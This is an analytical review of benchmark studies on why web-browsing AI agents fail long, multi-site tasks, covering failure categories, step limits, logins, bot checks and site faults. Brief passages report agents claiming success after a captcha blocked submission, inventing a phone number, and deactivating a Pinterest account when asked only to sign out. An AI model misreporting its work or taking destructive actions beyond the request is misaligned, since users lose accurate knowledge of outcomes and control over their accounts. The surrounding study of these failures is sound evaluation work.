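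Wang and colleagues also note that the two models' scores converge on long tasks, and suggest that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The convergence is weak evidence for this, because scores near zero are always close together. Opus 4.6 and Qwen also had similar scores on hard *Odysseys* tasks until Jang and colleagues raised the step limit.

### The kinds of failure in HORIZON

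To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge sort failed runs into seven categories. For example, an agent makes a planning error if it looks for the most popular comment without sorting by votes. It has a memory limitation if earlier information no longer fits in its context, and what they call catastrophic forgetting if it ignores an instruction that is still in its context.

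| Category | Share of web failures | Share of operating system failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 74.9% | 36.7% |
| Environment, such as a page the agent misreads after a change | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| Memory limitation | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| Misunderstood or unclear instruction | Not among the main causes | 25.9% |

Planning errors made up more than 72% of web failures for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Memory limitation accounted for 10.6% of GPT-5-mini's web failures and 2.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

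Wang and colleagues divide their published failure totals by domain and model rather than by task length, so the totals don't establish their claim that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Planning errors could make up a large share of failures overall whether that share rises, falls or stays constant with length. On the web, planning, environment and memory limitation account for 92.4% of failures, which leaves at most 7.6% for forgetting and the three other categories combined. This gives little support to their view that forgetting is a main bottleneck.

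The labelling method probably favours planning errors. According to the project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, the judge had to name one primary type of failure and the step where it first occurred, and planning errors often come first and lead to others. The category for errors that build up over a run accounted for 0.1% of operating system failures and none in the other domains, but a judge looking for the first failure would rarely choose it. The labels therefore don't show how often small errors accumulate.

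The judge agreed well with a human annotator on 40 failed runs (kappa 0.84). But two human experts agreed less with each other (kappa 0.61), so another person might have sorted many of the failures differently.

### Separating websites from steps

No published experiment appears to vary the number of websites while keeping the number of steps fixed. Several studies compare single-site and multi-site tasks, but the multi-site tasks are usually longer as well.

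In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), one version of a computer-use agent completed 70.7% of WebArena's 764 single-site tasks and 25.0% of its 48 cross-site tasks. Its successful runs took a median of nine decisions on single-site tasks and 17 on cross-site tasks. Similarly, in *MAS-Bench* (2025), people needed an average of 9.3 steps for phone tasks in one app and 17.7 for tasks that crossed apps.

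The pⁿ model gives a rough estimate of how much of each drop the extra steps could explain. If a task has about 1.9 times as many steps, the predicted success rate is the original rate raised to the power 1.9.

| Agent | One site or app | Several | Predicted from steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA version, websites | 70.7% | 25.0% | 52% |
| T3A, phone apps | 51.1% | 34.0% | 28% |
| MobileAgentV2, phone apps | 44.6% | 17.0% | 21% |
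| GUI-Owl-7B, phone apps | 40.2% | 8.5% | 18% |

The web agent did much worse than predicted, which could mean that crossing sites adds difficulty of its own. However, the step counts come only from its successful runs, which probably makes the cross-site tasks look shorter than they are. Among the phone agents, T3A did better than predicted and the other two did worse. With only 47 cross-app tasks, these results are consistent with switching apps lowering success moderately or not at all.

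Stronger agents seem to lose less when a task involves several sites. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 38.2% on single-site tasks and 13.5% on cross-site tasks. Scores for two coding agents dropped less, from 67.2% to 52.1% for OpenAI's Codex and from 65.7% to 55.2% for Anthropic's Claude Code. This comparison doesn't control for steps either, so Claude Code may be better at moving between sites or just at longer tasks.

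A task's difficulty also depends on which websites it adds. In *CAP*, Xu and colleagues found that average scores ranged from 0.033 out of 1 on the CDC's site to 0.139 on AccuWeather, with 0.048 on Google Flights. Adding Google Flights to a task may therefore make it harder because of that site's date pickers and filters, even if switching between sites causes no trouble.

A better experiment would use the same pages in every version of a task. Suppose the agent has to look up eight facts. Researchers could build the pages and host them on one, two or four websites, keeping the facts, their order and their dependencies the same. The single-site version would require one extra click wherever the multi-site version requires a move to another site, so both would have the same intrinsic horizon. The researchers would set the step limit at several times that horizon and report how many runs still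 reached the limit.

The first set of pages would look the same on every site, so any drop in success would come from moving between sites. A second set would give each site its own layout and vocabulary, to test Huang and colleagues' suggestion that agents have trouble adjusting to an unfamiliar site. Repeating both with four and sixteen lookups would show whether extra sites reduce success more in longer tasks.

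Such a test would need many runs, and WebArena has only 48 cross-site tasks. If each extra site carries a 5% chance of causing the agent to fail, going from one site to four would lower a 70% success rate to about 60%. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 350 runs of each version, or fewer if researchers compare results task by task.

*Switch-SWE* (2026) tests the effect of switching between programming tasks. It gives agents the same 200 coding tasks twice, once without interruption and once while alternating with four other unfinished tasks. Because the 200 tasks are the same in both conditions, differences in their difficulty can't explain the result. But the interrupted sessions also contain more work, so the result could reflect the longer history as well as the switching. A web version would have to keep the total amount of work the same in both conditions.

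## What the records of failed runs show

When an agent fails a long task, the record of its run usually contains many steps that look wrong, but only some of them affected the result. An agent may open a useless page and leave at once, then copy a wrong price into its notes with no visible sign of an error. To explain the failure, researchers have to find which step caused it and which of the user's requirements that step affected.

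### Finding the first consequential error

An agent doing the Tesla task from *Odysseys* could find suitable trailers but get the lease price, the matching rental and the cost comparison wrong.

Someone diagnosing this run would start from the failed requirements and work backwards. The comparison is wrong because the rental is too expensive. The rental is too expensive because the agent searched Zillow with a limit of $499, which it chose after reading the price of a different version of the car. Reading the wrong price is the first consequential error, and the person would label it "misreading". It caused the agent to fail three of the four requirements. It didn't affect the trailers, because their price limit came from the user.

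Researchers define this first error in ways that can give different answers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. *FALAT* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run. If the agent misread the lease price and also never wrote the comparison, the misreading is the first error under the first definition, but neither error is decisive under the second, because correcting one still leaves the other. Long tasks can contain several such errors, so there may be no single right answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for this by accepting more than one step as a correct answer. For tasks with a rubric, it makes more sense to look for the first error behind each failed item.

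Automated tools are still poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), an ordinary LLM judge picked the right step in only 2.0% to 3.6% of cases, while a method that first turned each run into a structured graph reached 28% to 31%. *FALAT*'s method reached 46.0% on one set of runs and 29.1% on a harder one. These tests cover agents in general rather than browser agents. The tools are scored against human labels, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says can take substantial expertise to produce and are often ambiguous.

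Changing a run and seeing what happens is more reliable. Researchers can plant a known error in a successful run, or correct one step of a failed run and replay the rest. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a system whose developers used both techniques to build its training data. Replaying a browser agent's run requires websites that researchers can reset to an earlier state.

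### Following one value across websites

State tracking means keeping a correct record of what the agent has found, what it has done and what remains. In the Tesla task, the agent has to find the lease price, carry it to Zillow, use it in a filter and report it. Suppose the correct price is $399 a month. The agent could lose or confuse it at any of these points:

| What the agent should do | What can go wrong | What the trajectory would contain |
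|---|---|---|
| Read $399 on the lease page | It reads the price of another version, or the amount due at signing | Notes that don't match the screenshot |
| Keep the price in its history | It never writes the price down, and the harness later drops the screenshot | A return to Tesla's site, or an invented price |
| Recall the price on Zillow | It uses another number, such as the trailer limit | Correct notes but a wrong search |
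| Set the price filter | It types the number, but the site doesn't apply it | Results that still include expensive homes |
| Note that the rental search is finished | It forgets that it already has a suitable rental | A second search for the same thing |
| Write the comparison | It attaches the price to the wrong item or leaves it out | Correct notes but a wrong answer |

Only some of these errors involve forgetting. An agent that doesn't notice an inactive filter may remember the price perfectly well.

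Similar errors occur in real runs. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) describes an agent that had to report the hourly rental price of a graphics chip. Its source listed the standard version at $3.09 and the 80-gigabyte version at $3.18, but the agent gave $3.09 for the 80-gigabyte version. In *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks on the web, an agent repeatedly tried to set a search field to "Abstract", but the site never registered the change.

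### How far to trust automatic labels

Liu and colleagues tried to trace wrong answers back through a much larger collection of runs. They ran 16 models once each on 100 long search tasks, producing 1,600 trajectories. The agents could search, open pages, read their text, look for a word and list links, but they couldn't click buttons or fill in forms. The results therefore concern finding and combining information more than operating websites.

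A language model first divided each final answer into separate items, such as one venue with its price, and checked each item against the pages the agent had cited. Two models, given the incorrect items, then reviewed the run round by round. They flagged any round that contained a defect and linked it to the incorrect items it related to. If their results differed, another call to one of the models decided.

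This process flagged 6,545 of 42,658 rounds. Liu and colleagues sorted the flags into ten types, and three types made up 79% of those with a label:

- the content broke one of the user's conditions (2,124 rounds);
- the evidence was too incomplete to support a claim (1,782);
- a required detail was missing (1,222).

The verdicts on the answers seem reliable. A human reviewer agreed with 94.5% of them in a sample of 946 items. The reviewer also confirmed 311 of 317 links (98.1%) between flagged rounds and wrong answers. But a confirmed link only means that the round and the answer shared a feature, such as a name or a price, not that the agent made a mistake in that round.

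The reviewer separately read 2,642 rounds from 100 runs, looking for any point where the agent explicitly misinterpreted something or committed to a wrong choice. The automatic process had flagged 349 of these rounds, but the reviewer found no such error in any of them because the two methods used different criteria. For example, one agent found a family membership that cost exactly $150 a year with its add-on, although the user wanted to pay less than $150. The automatic process flagged that round, but looking at an unsuitable option is a normal part of searching, and the agent's mistake was to include the membership in its answer.

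For this reason, we can't use the flags to determine when runs went wrong. Among the 850 runs with a flagged round linked to a wrong answer, the first such round had a median position of six. Liu and colleagues state that this round is not the first error, so the median is not evidence that agents go wrong early.

The reviewer's count of zero is surprising because the same reviewer judged 42% of the sampled answer items wrong. The check of rounds left out the final answers, so many errors may arise only when the agent chooses what to include and writes it up. But agents don't always write down what they conclude from a page, so a wrong belief could also form early and not show up until the answer.

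### How Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed on Odysseys

Jang and colleagues looked for patterns in the *Odysseys* runs that satisfied no rubric item. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 such runs within 100 steps, and in six of them it kept gathering information and never produced the document or other output the user wanted. GPT-5.4 had seven, and in four of those it wrote a long plan that correctly identified the pages to visit and the information to collect, then ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

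The zero-score runs make up only 11% of Opus 4.6's failures and 5% of GPT-5.4's. Even among zero-score runs, six out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The sample was also not random, because Jang and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code to flag and describe interesting examples, which they then reviewed. This method is reasonable for finding patterns, but it gives poor estimates of how common they are.

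Labeling Opus 4.6's pattern as over-investment in research also depends on hindsight. If a run stops at step 100 with an empty document, the research looks excessive, but the same research would look thorough if the agent continued and completed the document at step 160. Opus 4.6 completed 64 more tasks when it had 200 steps, so many of the runs that reached the 100-step limit were probably just unfinished.

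GPT-5.4 may have ended runs early by accident. A reply without an action usually ends the run, so a model that writes a plan in one turn and leaves the first step for the next could end the task unintentionally. Someone would have to check how the harness handled these replies before attributing the early endings to a lack of persistence.

Both models also scored zero on the tasks with 10 to 30 venues, such as the baseball trip, and often stalled on them while collecting schedules. There are at most seven such tasks, since GPT-5.4 scored zero on only seven tasks.

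Fan-out makes a task harder because each extra venue adds work, another chance of a mistake and another set of details to keep apart. In the stadium task, the amount of work alone may be enough to explain the failure. A hundred steps for 30 stadiums is about three per stadium, before any work on travel, hotels or food. Even an agent with a perfect memory would run out of steps if it looked up each stadium separately, so it would need a quicker method, such as reading many games from one schedule page.

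GPT-5.4 sometimes found such methods. In the task that called for ten knee surgeons, it pasted the whole table into the spreadsheet in a single action and satisfied every rubric item. These agents can therefore sometimes complete tasks with high fan-out, but they do much worse when they work through the items one at a time.

Some failures persisted when Opus 4.6 had 200 steps. Jang and colleagues say three types account for most of them, though they give no counts:

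- **Gathering without producing.** In a task to plan a birthday weekend in New York, the model spent 140 steps comparing one hotel group's rates across every weekend in May. It also found Yankees home games on Ticketmaster, but never opened the event pages to record prices and never wrote the trip summary.
- **Abandoning progress for a shortcut.** In a task about clinical trials, it had seven or eight of the trials open in tabs when it switched to fetching them with Python code. It never filled in the document, and all seven rubric items failed.
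- **Running out of steps on tasks with high fan-out.** In a task comparing academic job-market results, it took about 175 steps to compile the details of Indiana University's graduate program and ran out before it could compare programs.

These examples are better evidence of poor judgement than the runs that stopped at 100 steps. A person planning the birthday weekend would probably have settled on a few dates long before step 140.

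### Loops and lost objectives

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had to return to an earlier task after a long interruption. They took 56 web tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two parts. The second part left out information the agent could get only from the first. For example, after finding hotels near an airport, the agent might have to find restaurants near "that airport".

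Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks into the agent's history until it reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They left the browser on the last page of the last unrelated task. Without the interruption, the models completed 40–50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini completed 21.2% and GPT-4.1 completed 2.7%.

The table gives the outcomes for each model across all the history lengths tested.

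| Model | Looped until the step limit | Reached the limit without looping | Stopped too early | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% | 33.9% |

An agent in a loop usually repeated the same useless action until it ran out of steps, despite instructions to recognise loops and try something else. Chung and colleagues call the second category "inefficient progress", but that overstates the progress in many of these runs, where the agent was searching the wrong part of the site or a different site.

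In most runs where the agent never got back to the right website, it continued the last unrelated task. One agent was supposed to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico but kept searching Yelp for restaurants, which was the previous task. In other runs, the agent retained only part of the information it needed. One returned to the Carnival cruise site but had lost the user's route, from Miami to the Bahamas, so it ran a general search and stopped.

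Between 48% and 77% of failures after an interruption, depending on the model, happened because the agent didn't return to the right site. When Claude 3.7 did return, it completed about 48% of the tasks, similar to the models' success rates without an interruption, so its main difficulty seems to have been returning to the site. GPT-4.1 completed only 25% of the tasks after returning, so it had other problems too.

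In this study, agents did much worse with longer histories, even though the histories still fit into the models' context windows. Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, cite the study as evidence that agents fail by looping and losing track of their goals rather than by exhausting their context. They are right that the agents didn't run out of context, but the length of the history still mattered.

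The test was also harsher than most long tasks in one respect, because everything in the inserted history was irrelevant and the browser was on the wrong site. In the Tesla task, most of the history would concern the same request. All four models are much older than the best agents of late 2026.

### Agents that finish but fail

Some agents stop too soon, which is the opposite of Opus 4.6's problem. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) studied questions that require several facts from different pages, such as the submission deadlines for every track of a conference. The researchers trained a small model, WebExplorer-8B, with reinforcement learning and tested it on 150 questions, allowing up to 16 rounds of searching and reading per question.

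After training on the most successful mix of data, the model answered 96.0% of the questions, up from 50.7%, which is 68 more answers. The share it answered fully correctly rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%, or 17 more questions.

The researchers then looked for three patterns in the runs without a fully correct answer, 117 from before training and 100 from after.

| Pattern | How they identified it | What tends to trigger it | Before training | After training |
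|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least five similar searches in a row that find nothing new | The relevant page uses different words from the question | 31% | 25% |
| Early stop | An answer in the first half of the rounds with less than 60% of the facts | A list of four or more items spread over different pages | 14% | 39% |
| Synthesis collapse | A poor answer although the agent had found at least 80% of the facts | A table with several rows | 7% | 18% |

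In one loop, the agent had to find who held editorial roles connected with VLDB, a database conference and journal. It had already found relevant roles under different titles, but it kept searching for "VLDB journal editorial board" and finally reported that it had found nothing. In one early stop, the agent had to list animated Angry Birds series and stopped searching after finding two of the seven. Synthesis collapse happened with the conference deadlines, where the agent found different dates for the different tracks but gave October 21 for all eight.

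Raising the limit on rounds from 8 to 16 increased the share of fully correct answers from 28.0% to 33.3%. But most of the trained models' runs ended after seven or eight rounds, and only 6 to 12 of the 150 reached the limit. Raising the context limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens slightly lowered average answer quality in all three versions of the trained model. The larger context helped with the VLDB question, apparently because early findings stayed available, but it couldn't help an agent that stopped too soon or mixed up facts it already had.

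Early stopping is probably at least partly a result of the model's training, rather than an unavoidable effect of long tasks. The reward gave points for a correct answer, but also for formatting the answer well and using the tools properly. One answer that got nothing right still earned 0.8 points, more than the model would have earned for not answering.

Whether a run counts as an early stop also depends on its result. An agent that answers in round seven with half the facts counts as stopping early, but it would count as efficient if it had found them all. It may have misread a page and mistakenly treated an incomplete list as complete.

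### Forgetting, poor planning, misreading or bad stopping decisions

The same record can often support several explanations. In the New York weekend task, Opus 4.6 may have forgotten the summary while comparing hotel rates. It may have remembered the summary but planned badly and spent too many steps on hotels. Or it may not have recognised that it already had enough rates to choose from. In each case, the record would contain 140 steps of research and no summary.

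Asking the agent during the run what remains to be done would help separate these explanations. If it mentions the summary but then goes back to comparing hotels, it hasn't forgotten the summary.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, ran a similar test on customer-service tasks. They told each model to end every message to the customer with a label for the stage the task had reached, then compared the labels with the actual state of the system. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, at most 11.5% of the labels given partway through a task were correct. Most of the wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed.

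The much newer GPT-6 Astra was right in all 726 reports it made partway through a task, but in only 48.1% of those it made after the task was complete. In the rest, it described the task as less finished than it was. An agent with this tendency might keep gathering information after it has enough. However, a wrong report doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the task, since GPT-5.5 completed one task even though both of its reports partway through were wrong.

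A misreading can also look like another kind of failure. An agent in *WebDS* repeated the same filtered search for dozens of steps, although the page showed that the filter hadn't been applied. Someone sorting failures by how they ended would call this a loop, but it began when the agent misread the page. Another agent went to the American Physical Therapy Association's site instead of the American Public Transportation Association's, so any work it did there was useless. Hsu and colleagues give no counts for these types of failure, so we can't tell from the examples how common they are.

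Gaur and Lane suggest that loops and lost goals both happen because agents reread the whole page at every step. The text version of a page is often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens long, and nearly all of it is irrelevant to the next action. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a position to investigate and report no experiment. It also can't fully explain the results of Chung and colleagues, who inserted a history of thoughts, actions, reflections and web addresses. That history caused success to collapse even though it didn't include the contents of the pages.

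Failure labels probably undercount misreading, because a run with a misread price looks normal in the record, while a loop is easy to spot. An LLM judge attributed about three-quarters of HORIZON's web failures to planning. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, where a script checked each value, misreading caused at least 48% of the lost points for every model examined closely. The tasks and models differ, but part of the difference in results may come from how the researchers looked for errors.

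Different agents seem to have had different main problems. Opus 4.6 seems mostly to have used its steps poorly on the longest *Odysseys* tasks, the older models tested by Chung and colleagues lost track of their objective after an interruption, and the small trained model stopped too soon. Replaying failed runs with one change would test these explanations. If a reminder about the summary at step 140 were enough to make the New York run succeed, forgetting would be the likely cause. If the agent acknowledged the reminder but went back to the hotel rates, the cause would more likely be poor planning or an inability to tell when it had enough information.

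## What live websites add: logins, blocks and changing pages

An agent can plan well and remember everything it has read but still fail because a website blocks it. In the Tesla task, a verification screen on Zillow could prevent the agent from finding the rental and making the final comparison, even if it had read the lease price correctly. Each additional website adds another chance of being blocked, even if the agent takes only a few steps there.

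### How a website can stop a run

Many sites cover the page with a cookie notice or a subscription offer, which the agent has to close before it can do anything else. Some require an account, and logging in may require a code from the user's phone. Others check whether the visitor is a person and deny access if the check fails. The agent also has to find its way around an unfamiliar layout and operate any date pickers, sliders or menus. Pages may load slowly, load without their buttons or return an error. Prices, stock and layouts also change, so an agent may fail a task it completed a few days earlier.

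A cookie notice takes a step or two, which matters mainly when the agent is short of steps. A block is worse because the agent can't meet any requirement that depends on that site, even with more steps. Blocks lower q, the per-site factor in the probability model.

### The sites that benchmarks leave out

Researchers often remove these barriers before testing agents. Jang and colleagues screened the browsing journeys behind *Odysseys* partly by whether the task required a login. They later used a language model with web search to confirm that the remaining sites were accessible. They also designed the tasks around searching and comparing rather than buying things or submitting forms.

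For *CAP*, Xu and colleagues started with 139 high-traffic sites and dropped the 31 that block automated access or require a login. They argue that keeping these sites would confuse an agent's ability with barriers in its environment. Excluding them makes sense for measuring ability, but people's errands often involve such sites.

Leaving these sites out affects multi-site tasks most. Suppose a user's tasks drew their sites at random from the original 139:

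| Sites in the task | Share of tasks that involve an excluded site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 72% |

If an agent completes 80% of one-site tasks and 60% of three-site tasks on the accessible sites, but fails every task that involves an excluded site, users would see success rates of 62% and 28%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 34, so a benchmark without the excluded sites can understate how much success falls for users as tasks involve more sites. The difference would be smaller for people whose browser is already logged in or who can log in themselves during the task.

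Sites that pass such a filter can still become inaccessible later. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reuses some *Odysseys* tasks but leaves out 12 because a site blocked automated access or did not load. It seems to have drawn from only 50 to 55 *Odysseys* tasks, so more than a fifth of them were unusable six months after *Odysseys* came out.

In the original *Odysseys* tests, however, the remaining barriers seem to have had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks. With two or three sites per task, that is about one failure per hundred sites visited, including failures caused by the agent itself. At that rate, site problems would lower success on a six-site task by about 5%. This estimate rests on a single failure, and hard tasks may involve better-protected sites, but blocks are unlikely to explain most of the model's drop to 11.0%.

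### Everyday tasks with most barriers left in

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The tasks cover 144 live platforms, and each ends with a transaction or submission on a particular site. The researchers used software to intercept the final request so that agents wouldn't place real orders. People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task.

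Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models but completed only 33.3% of the tasks. It had completed 82.2% of the easy *Odysseys* tasks, many of which involve more websites. A short task on one site can therefore be harder for an agent than a task that spans several sites, if the short task requires an account and ends in a transaction.

GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5% of the tasks, but the websites were probably not the main reason. In at least half of its 153 runs, the browser sent no web requests, and 85 runs ended because the agent quit. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web with a different harness. Those tasks also use live websites, but each involves a single site and most involve finding information.

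Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs to find out what had gone wrong. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| A bot check blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It kept repeating actions on a changing page | 3 |
| It invented details, such as a phone number | 2 |

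Bot checks and logins played a part in up to half of these failures. If the same share applies to all 102 tasks that Sonnet 4.6 failed, removing these barriers could at most have doubled its success rate, to about 67%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those runs would have failed later for another reason.

One agent, GLM-5, had to apply for an apartment on Zillow. After a bot check blocked it, it switched to a different rental site but submitted nothing there either. Switching sites could do more harm in a multi-site task, because the agent might use a result from the wrong site in later steps.

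Other runs failed because of awkward controls. To create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, the agent had to pick four meeting times in a calendar. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view and entered them one by one. GPT-5.4 tried to operate the calendar with code and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash repeated an invalid command more than a hundred times until it ran out of time.

Barriers also make runs longer. Among runs that got under way, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the extra calls to repeated attempts to pass a bot check or submit a form. A run may therefore be long because a site blocked the agent rather than because the task required many steps.

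*ClawBench* scores may overstate how many orders would have gone through. The eight models passed about 215 of their 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs reached the final request. An agent can also pass if something stopped it at a permitted point after it had completed every earlier step, so nearly half of the passes must either depend on that rule or be grading errors. TIGER-Lab's leaderboard, which now includes a second set of 130 newer tasks, ranks agents first by whether their final request matched the task.

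Even *ClawBench* leaves out the strictest barriers, such as mandatory phone codes and government ID checks. Its published results come from models that were current in spring 2026. Sonnet 4.6 still leads Steel.dev's list for this benchmark, but the list has no results from the newest models.

### Reading pages and changing things on them

*Web Bench* provides the most direct comparison of reading tasks with state-changing ones. Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, created it with the evaluation company Halluminate. It contains 5,750 tasks on 452 popular websites. In the read tasks the agent finds information, while in the write tasks it logs in, fills out forms, enters verification codes or downloads files.

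All the agents did much worse on the write tasks. Skyvern ranks its own agent first on these, and it ran several competitors on its own browser infrastructure, so the ranking deserves some caution. The drop on write tasks is more credible, because Skyvern's agent shows it too and it fits the *ClawBench* results. People checked the outcome of every run. But the agents are from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

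This comparison does not show that changing data is hard in itself, because an agent that can fill out a form may never reach it if it can't log in. Skyvern separates agent failures, such as misreading a page, from infrastructure failures, such as a blocked site or an unsolved captcha. But the two can occur together. Some agents clicked "Submit" and reported success although a captcha had appeared. The site caused the interruption, but the agent's false report meant the user wouldn't know to finish the job.

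### Finding settings on unfamiliar sites

An agent can also get lost after it has logged in. *WebSP-Eval*, a study by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, tested eight models on 200 security and privacy tasks across 28 live sites. Typical tasks include turning off certain emails or hiding part of a profile. The tasks are short, averaging about five actions besides scrolling and waiting. The test harness handles any login before the agent starts, and the study excluded sites that require multi-factor authentication.

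Each model attempted every task once with directions to the right page and once without.

| Model | With directions | Without directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 20.0% |

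The average success rate fell from 57% to 52% without directions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 had drops too large to be likely due to chance, since each model attempted each version just once. If finding the right page lowered success by the average proportion on every site, an agent would lose about 29% of its successes on a four-site task. With Gemini 3 Pro's smaller drop, the loss would be about 9%. Settings pages are often well hidden, so the loss should be smaller on tasks that mainly involve reading public pages.

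Results also varied from site to site. Gemini 3 Pro completed all ten tasks on Reddit but only 8 of 17 on the games platform Steam. In one Steam task, it changed the right settings but never scrolled down to the save button. Mistakes on account pages can be serious. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when asked only to sign out.

Success also depended on the account's initial settings. For 62 tasks, Ramesh and colleagues tested the same instruction with the relevant settings initially on and initially off. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in both cases for 22 tasks, only when the settings started on for 19, and only when they started off for 8. The models often changed a setting that was already correct.

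The researchers then gave each model two more attempts at a subset of the tasks, without directions. The subset contained every task the model had failed, plus up to two per site that it had completed, so scores on it are lower than on the full set.

Sonnet 4.5 completed 70% of its subset at least once in three attempts, but only 22% all three times. This implies that in the last two attempts it completed about 39 of the 78 tasks it had first failed, but succeeded both times on only about 28 of the 51 it had first completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, completing 90% of its subset at least once and 51% all three times. The models' randomness may explain much of this variation, but the study does not separate its effect from that of changes to the sites.

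### Adding faults to the same tasks

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks to separate the effect of unreliable websites from that of long tasks. Its software sits between the agent and the website and alters some pages before they reach the agent. The tasks and the agent stay the same, so task length can't explain a drop in the score.

They tested three common faults:

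- a network error, where the page is slow and then shows an error message instead of its content;
- a server error, where the site returns error code 500;
- a JavaScript failure, where the page's scripts arrive ten seconds late and some buttons or images don't work.

A person would usually reload the page in all three cases, so Kara and colleagues also tested the agents with an instruction to refresh after an error. They ran GPT-4o on WebArena and REAL, which consist of replica sites, and on WebVoyager, which uses live ones, with a different harness for each benchmark.

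| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network errors, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server errors, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Site faults can therefore cause a large decline in performance even when the task does not get longer. The size of the decline depends on how well the agent recovers. Instructing the agent to refresh the page reversed nearly all the harm from network errors on WebVoyager but did not help on REAL. The result for server errors on WebVoyager is less certain, because the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25% while its table gives 11 points.

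The faults also shortened the average run on WebArena from 12.6 steps to about three, as the agent usually gave up. On WebVoyager, network errors lengthened the average run from 17.1 steps to 24.4, close to the limit of 30.

JavaScript delays made little difference on WebVoyager but did more harm on the replicas. Kara and colleagues explain that the replicas load fewer scripts, so delaying a few of them disrupts more of the page. The same fault can therefore affect a replica and a live site differently.

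Recovering from errors matters more as tasks involve more sites. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of a server error. If errors cost an agent the same share of its successes as they did GPT-4o on WebArena, it would lose about 3% of its successes on one-site tasks and 14% on five-site tasks. If it recovered as well as GPT-4o did on WebVoyager when told to refresh, it would lose less than 1% even on five-site tasks.

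GPT-4o is much older than the best agents of late 2026, which probably recover better from faults. In 23 *Odysseys* runs, GPT-5.4 still found the product details it needed after a page failed to display properly. *WAREX* is therefore better evidence that faults can cause a decline than of how large the decline is now.

### Tasks that expire

Tasks on live websites also go out of date. Yuan and colleagues cite two estimates for Mind2Web, an early collection of web tasks. One is that 12% of a sample expired within a year, and the other is that nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years.

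Tasks that involve more sites should become outdated sooner. If each site has a 12% chance of breaking its part of a task within a year, and sites change independently, 32% of three-site tasks and 47% of five-site tasks would break in that time. Unless researchers remove or update the broken tasks, even a perfect agent would fail more often on tasks with more sites.

Careful wording can keep a task valid for longer. One *Odysseys* task asks whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, which the agent can answer correctly even if the pot is out of stock. The weather task is more fragile because it requires the snowfall figure from a winter forecast graphic that may not exist in July. Jang and colleagues also describe Navi-Bench, which generates its questions and success criteria from the current date and state of the websites.

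Two agents may see different pages even on the same day. Sites test new designs on some visitors and vary what they show by region and account. Cookie notices, for example, depend partly on local privacy law. Sites can also change during a study. Steam renamed its settings page "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing" while Ramesh and colleagues were running their experiments.

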